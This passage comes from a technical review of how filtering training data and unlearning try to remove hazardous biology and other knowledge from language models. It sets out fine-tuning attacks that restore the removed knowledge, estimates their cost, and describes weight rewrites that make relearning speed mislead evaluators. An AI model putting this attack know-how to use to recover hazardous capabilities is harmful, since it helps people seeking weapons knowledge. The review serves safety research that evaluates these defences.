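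O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, so the options never appeared together in the model's input.

Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model for comparison, trains low-rank adapters in six layers to make the internal vectors for hazardous text perpendicular to their original directions, while leaving the vectors for other text unchanged. When the options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, slightly better than circuit breaking. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did. A model that suppresses its knowledge can therefore score below one that never had it, and someone who looked only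 at that test would wrongly conclude that it knows less.

Filtering did no measurable harm to general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But the filters removed a lot of text, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

### What further training restored

They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking.

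A second attack used only WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. If models could learn hazardous biology from these articles, the filtered models' scores should have risen too. The knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must therefore have been in their weights all along.

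Circuit breaking used adapters, but without a version that trains all the weights, its failure says nothing about the effect of low rank.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about hazardous biology to the last stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the truth but often raised their test scores, perhaps because a model learns what exam questions on a subject tend to look like even from false text about it.

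Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract of the relevant paper. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking blocked answers even when the abstract was supplied, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. By the definition of erasure, a filtered model that takes an answer from its prompt hasn't failed. The source of the answer may not matter to someone worried about weapons, although a person who can find the right abstract has less need of the model.

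### Viral proteins

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports less encouraging results. The team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, studied ESM-2, a transformer that learns by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights on 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

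The filter weakened predictions for viral proteins but barely affected those for other proteins. One test measures how well a model's predictions about mutations match the ranking found in laboratory experiments, where a correlation of 1 is perfect. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had predicted best.

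Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the relevant data.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The largest protein models needed roughly a billion tokens to recover, about 0.3% of their pretraining data, while O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 0.06%. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack on a Deep Ignorance model costs about $50, so by their standard its filtering isn't durable either. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with unlearning, which fails much sooner, whereas Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker can afford.

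The bigger difference is in the data. Most viral protein sequences are public, so an attacker has little to collect. By contrast, the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. They think assembling it, rather than getting enough computing power, may become the main obstacle. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how good the texts have to be.

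The studies also measured different things. Predicting amino acids in a viral protein relies on regularities shared across a whole family, so training on some members should help with the others. Training on some facts helps less with questions about separate facts. Recovery in either study does not mean that the filter left the knowledge in place, because both attacks trained on the material that the filter had removed.

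One of the protein experiments shows how a relearning test can mislead. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. In an unlearned model, that would look like hidden knowledge coming back. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the gap narrowed by only roughly a fifth, from about 0.116 to 0.091.

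### Models that resist longer than an ignorant one

Slow relearning does not measure erasure, because a model can be made to resist relearning longer than one that never had the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) built such models in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data and, once every 50 training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

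The table also includes token filtering, which hides individual medical words rather than whole documents, and, in the third row, RMU applied to a model trained on filtered data. The last column shows how much worse the largest models were at medical questions before the attack, measured as the increase in loss over the unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens to recover, 113 million weights | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion weights | Increase in loss on medical questions |
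|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 1.27 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 4.69 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 4.09 |

At the larger size, gradient ascent during pretraining made the model about 20 times as hard to train on medicine as filtering alone did. The model still predicted other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, so general damage doesn't explain the difference. Before the attack, the model treated with RMU was the worst at medicine, but RMU hardly slowed its recovery.

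Even so, two million tokens is very little, and filtering alone was undone after 100,000, compared with hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*. The measure probably accounts for much of the difference, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, long before it knows enough medicine to answer questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses a similar measure. In its models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, although undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as many.

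Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, explain why the speed of relearning can't settle what a model knows. The same function can have many sets of weights, and gradient descent moves faster from some than from others. Suppose a model's output is a × b × x. It makes no difference to the output whether a and b are both 1, or a is 10 and b is 0.1. But a training step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so it changes their product in proportion to

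a² + b²

This is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast from the same small step.

They rewrote the weights of the public Deep Ignorance models in a similar way, without changing any output. One version of the filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did. A rewritten version of the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it kept all its knowledge of hazardous biology. They also constructed a simple model that relearns the answers in one step, although its outputs reveal nothing about them.

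Rosati and colleagues suggest that, after allowing for this, filtering may provide little or no resistance. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from runs of at most 293 updates. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model scored 45% before the rewriting and 54% after it, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model. With three runs each, the remaining six-point gap could be noise, but it could also reflect knowledge that the filter had kept out.

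The speed of relearning is therefore poor evidence in either direction, even when the model is undamaged.

### Why the order of training matters

A developer may not be able to match a retain model's predictions, a goal called *retrain equivalence*, with a fixed unlearning procedure. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves that methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO, can't reach this goal for every model if training happened in stages.

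The proof is for linear regression. Two models train on the same datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights, because each stage pulls the weights towards its own data. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the forget set. If X holds the k forget inputs as rows, η is the step size and Δ₀ is the initial difference between the two models' weights, the difference after t steps is

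Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀

Multiplying by this matrix stretches every part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set, so the models move apart exponentially. With one weight, one forget input equal to 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2. Weights that start at 1.0 and 1.1 would be 0.6 apart after 10 steps and 3.8 apart after 20. Two models close to the same retain model must also be close to each other, so once these two are far enough apart, at least one of them is far from the retain model.

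The proof doesn't account for the fact that a developer who left out the forget set would also get a different retain model from each order. This doesn't change the long-run result, because the two retain models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. A more serious limitation is that gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs for long enough, so order matters in practice only if it makes a difference within the first few steps.

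The order of training affected how quickly models unlearned in the experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They tried the refusal stage in each of the four positions, then made every model unlearn it. After one pass of gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal in Llama 3.1 8B had fallen by 14.9 if refusals had been taught first and by 2.9 if they had been taught last. With NPO, it fell by 2.2 and 0.7. Models unlearned refusals most slowly when they had learned them last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The effect on mathematical ability also varied with the order, by more than 20 percentage points in some models.

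This seems at odds with Deeb and Roger's finding that invented facts from fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. But they measured how much knowledge came back after unlearning, while this experiment measured how quickly the answers became unlikely during unlearning.

In a smaller, direct test of depth, researchers trained six copies of Llama 3.2 3B on three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests, a refusal and two differently worded answers. Each copy learned the responses in a different order. The researchers then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two wordings. In four of the six models, only that wording became unlikely. In the other two, both answers became less likely than the refusal. The unlearning method was the same each time, so how far the forgetting extended to the other wording depended on earlier training. The experiment used one base model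 and few prompts, and rewording is the easiest of the depth tests, but the results show that success on one model doesn't guarantee the same depth on another.

The proof doesn't cover methods that also train on retained data, such as gradient difference and RMU. Those methods may be less sensitive to a model's training history, but that is untested here. Developers who didn't train the original model often can't find out that history.

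### Layered unlearning

Besides Xiao and colleagues, who worked on minor components, several teams have tried to make removal after training deeper. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so relearning any part of the set switches the mechanism off and brings back the rest.

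Their remedy is to split the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearn them in stages. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. To forget A but not B, the model needs a mechanism specific to A, which should stay in place when someone later retrains the model on B.

In this test, Zephyr 7B was retrained on one part of the hazardous questions from WMDP and tested on the others. After layered RMU, retraining on part C brought accuracy on part A to only 26%, compared with 43% after ordinary RMU. Layered RMU gave no such protection in the other direction, where retraining on part A brought accuracy on part C to 50%, compared with 45% after ordinary RMU. The table averages the results over all six pairs of parts, for retraining on test questions and on ordinary text about the subject.

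| Method | Accuracy after retraining on questions | Accuracy after retraining on text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% |
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% |

For RMU, the benefit of layering nearly disappears when the attacker uses ordinary text. For SimNPO, layering lowers accuracy by about nine points in both cases, but accuracy stays well above the 25% expected from guessing.

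Qian and colleagues, who designed layered unlearning, say that it adds more suppression and doesn't delete anything. It partly resists relearning from related material, but they didn't test it against fine-tuning on unrelated text, an attack that defeated circuit breaking but not filtering.

### Re-inserting blocks into the original model

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, aim at the layers that hold the knowledge. They suspect that unlearning fails because a few "cover layers" learn to hide the answer, after which the other layers have no reason to change. Their method, KUnBR, first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then estimates each layer's "knowledge density" from how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on that layer's weights:

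density of layer l = average over F of the sum of |∂L/∂w| over all weights w in layer l

KUnBR groups neighbouring layers into blocks. It takes a block with a high density from the unlearned model and puts it into a copy of the original model, then freezes all the other layers and applies gradient difference again. It then returns the block to the unlearned model and repeats the process with the next one.

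Freezing the later layers rules out the late neuron that cancels polonium, but the block itself could still learn to cancel what earlier layers have written. Neither the density measure nor Fisher information reliably shows where knowledge is stored. Guo and colleagues exclude the last two layers because their gradients are large for reasons other than stored knowledge.

The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one part of the forget set before and after retraining on the rest, as in Deeb and Roger's test.

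| Facts | Original model | Gradient difference, before and after retraining | KUnBR, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented birthdays | 99.3% | 64.9%, 80.2% | 36.9%, 43.9% |
| Hazardous knowledge | 65.6% | 30.5%, 62.4% | 29.2%, 38.8% |
| Years of events | 63.2% | 25.9%, 68.3% | 25.9%, 36.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.7% | 35.0%, 57.6% | 16.5%, 28.0% |

These are large improvements, and the model's general abilities stayed close to those under the other methods. The advantage was smaller on Zephyr 7B, where gradient difference did slightly better on birthdays (46.5% against 47.1%).

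Some results also suggest that something other than forgetting is involved. A model without the knowledge should score about 25% on MMLU by guessing, but the model treated with KUnBR scored 16.5%, which suggests that it was avoiding right answers. After retraining, accuracy on questions about the years of events ranged from 15% to 50%, depending on the choice of blocks. It would help to know how well the treated models learned the questions they were retrained on, since a model that has become hard to train would also recover little.

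In Deeb and Roger's experiment, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31% after retraining. The comparison is rough, but KUnBR's 44% suggests that some of the information survived. Guo and colleagues don't report a comparison of this kind or a test of the model's internal states.

### Activation signatures

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, claim to achieve true erasure with a low-rank adapter. They run the model on many prompts about one person or thing and record the activity in its MLP layers. The average difference between this activity and random noise gives a direction d, the subject's signature. A "capsule" then removes that direction from each internal vector h while the model runs:

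h' = h + α(h·d)d, with α starting at −1

If h is (3,4) and d is (1,0), then h' is (0,4). This step only filters the model's activity, so deleting the capsule would undo it. The last step therefore trains an adapter so that the model refuses even without the capsule. The loss rewards refusals and penalises both the original answer and any mention of the subject's name.

When used to remove 20 TOFU authors, the method had a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.29 for NPO and 0.45 for SimNPO, and kept the model as useful as a retain model. Its score is excellent for a demanding version of the test, but forget quality depends only on the model's output probabilities.

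Mahmood and colleagues' evidence for erasure inside the model is weaker than their term "true erasure" suggests. They use the term when the model rarely names the subject and gives the name little probability early in its answer. Both measures come from the output, and the training directly penalises the name, so a model that had learned to refuse without naming anyone would pass even if its middle layers still contained the knowledge. The researchers also don't always follow their definition. They classed one version of Llama 3.1 8B as hiding the knowledge, although it never named the subject and gave the name a probability far below their limit.

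The experiments included only one run per model, with weights rounded to 4 bits, and no test of whether jailbreaks or further fine-tuning bring the knowledge back. Those tests matter most here because the adapter learns from refusals, much like the training that left "I don't know" models with very low depth scores.
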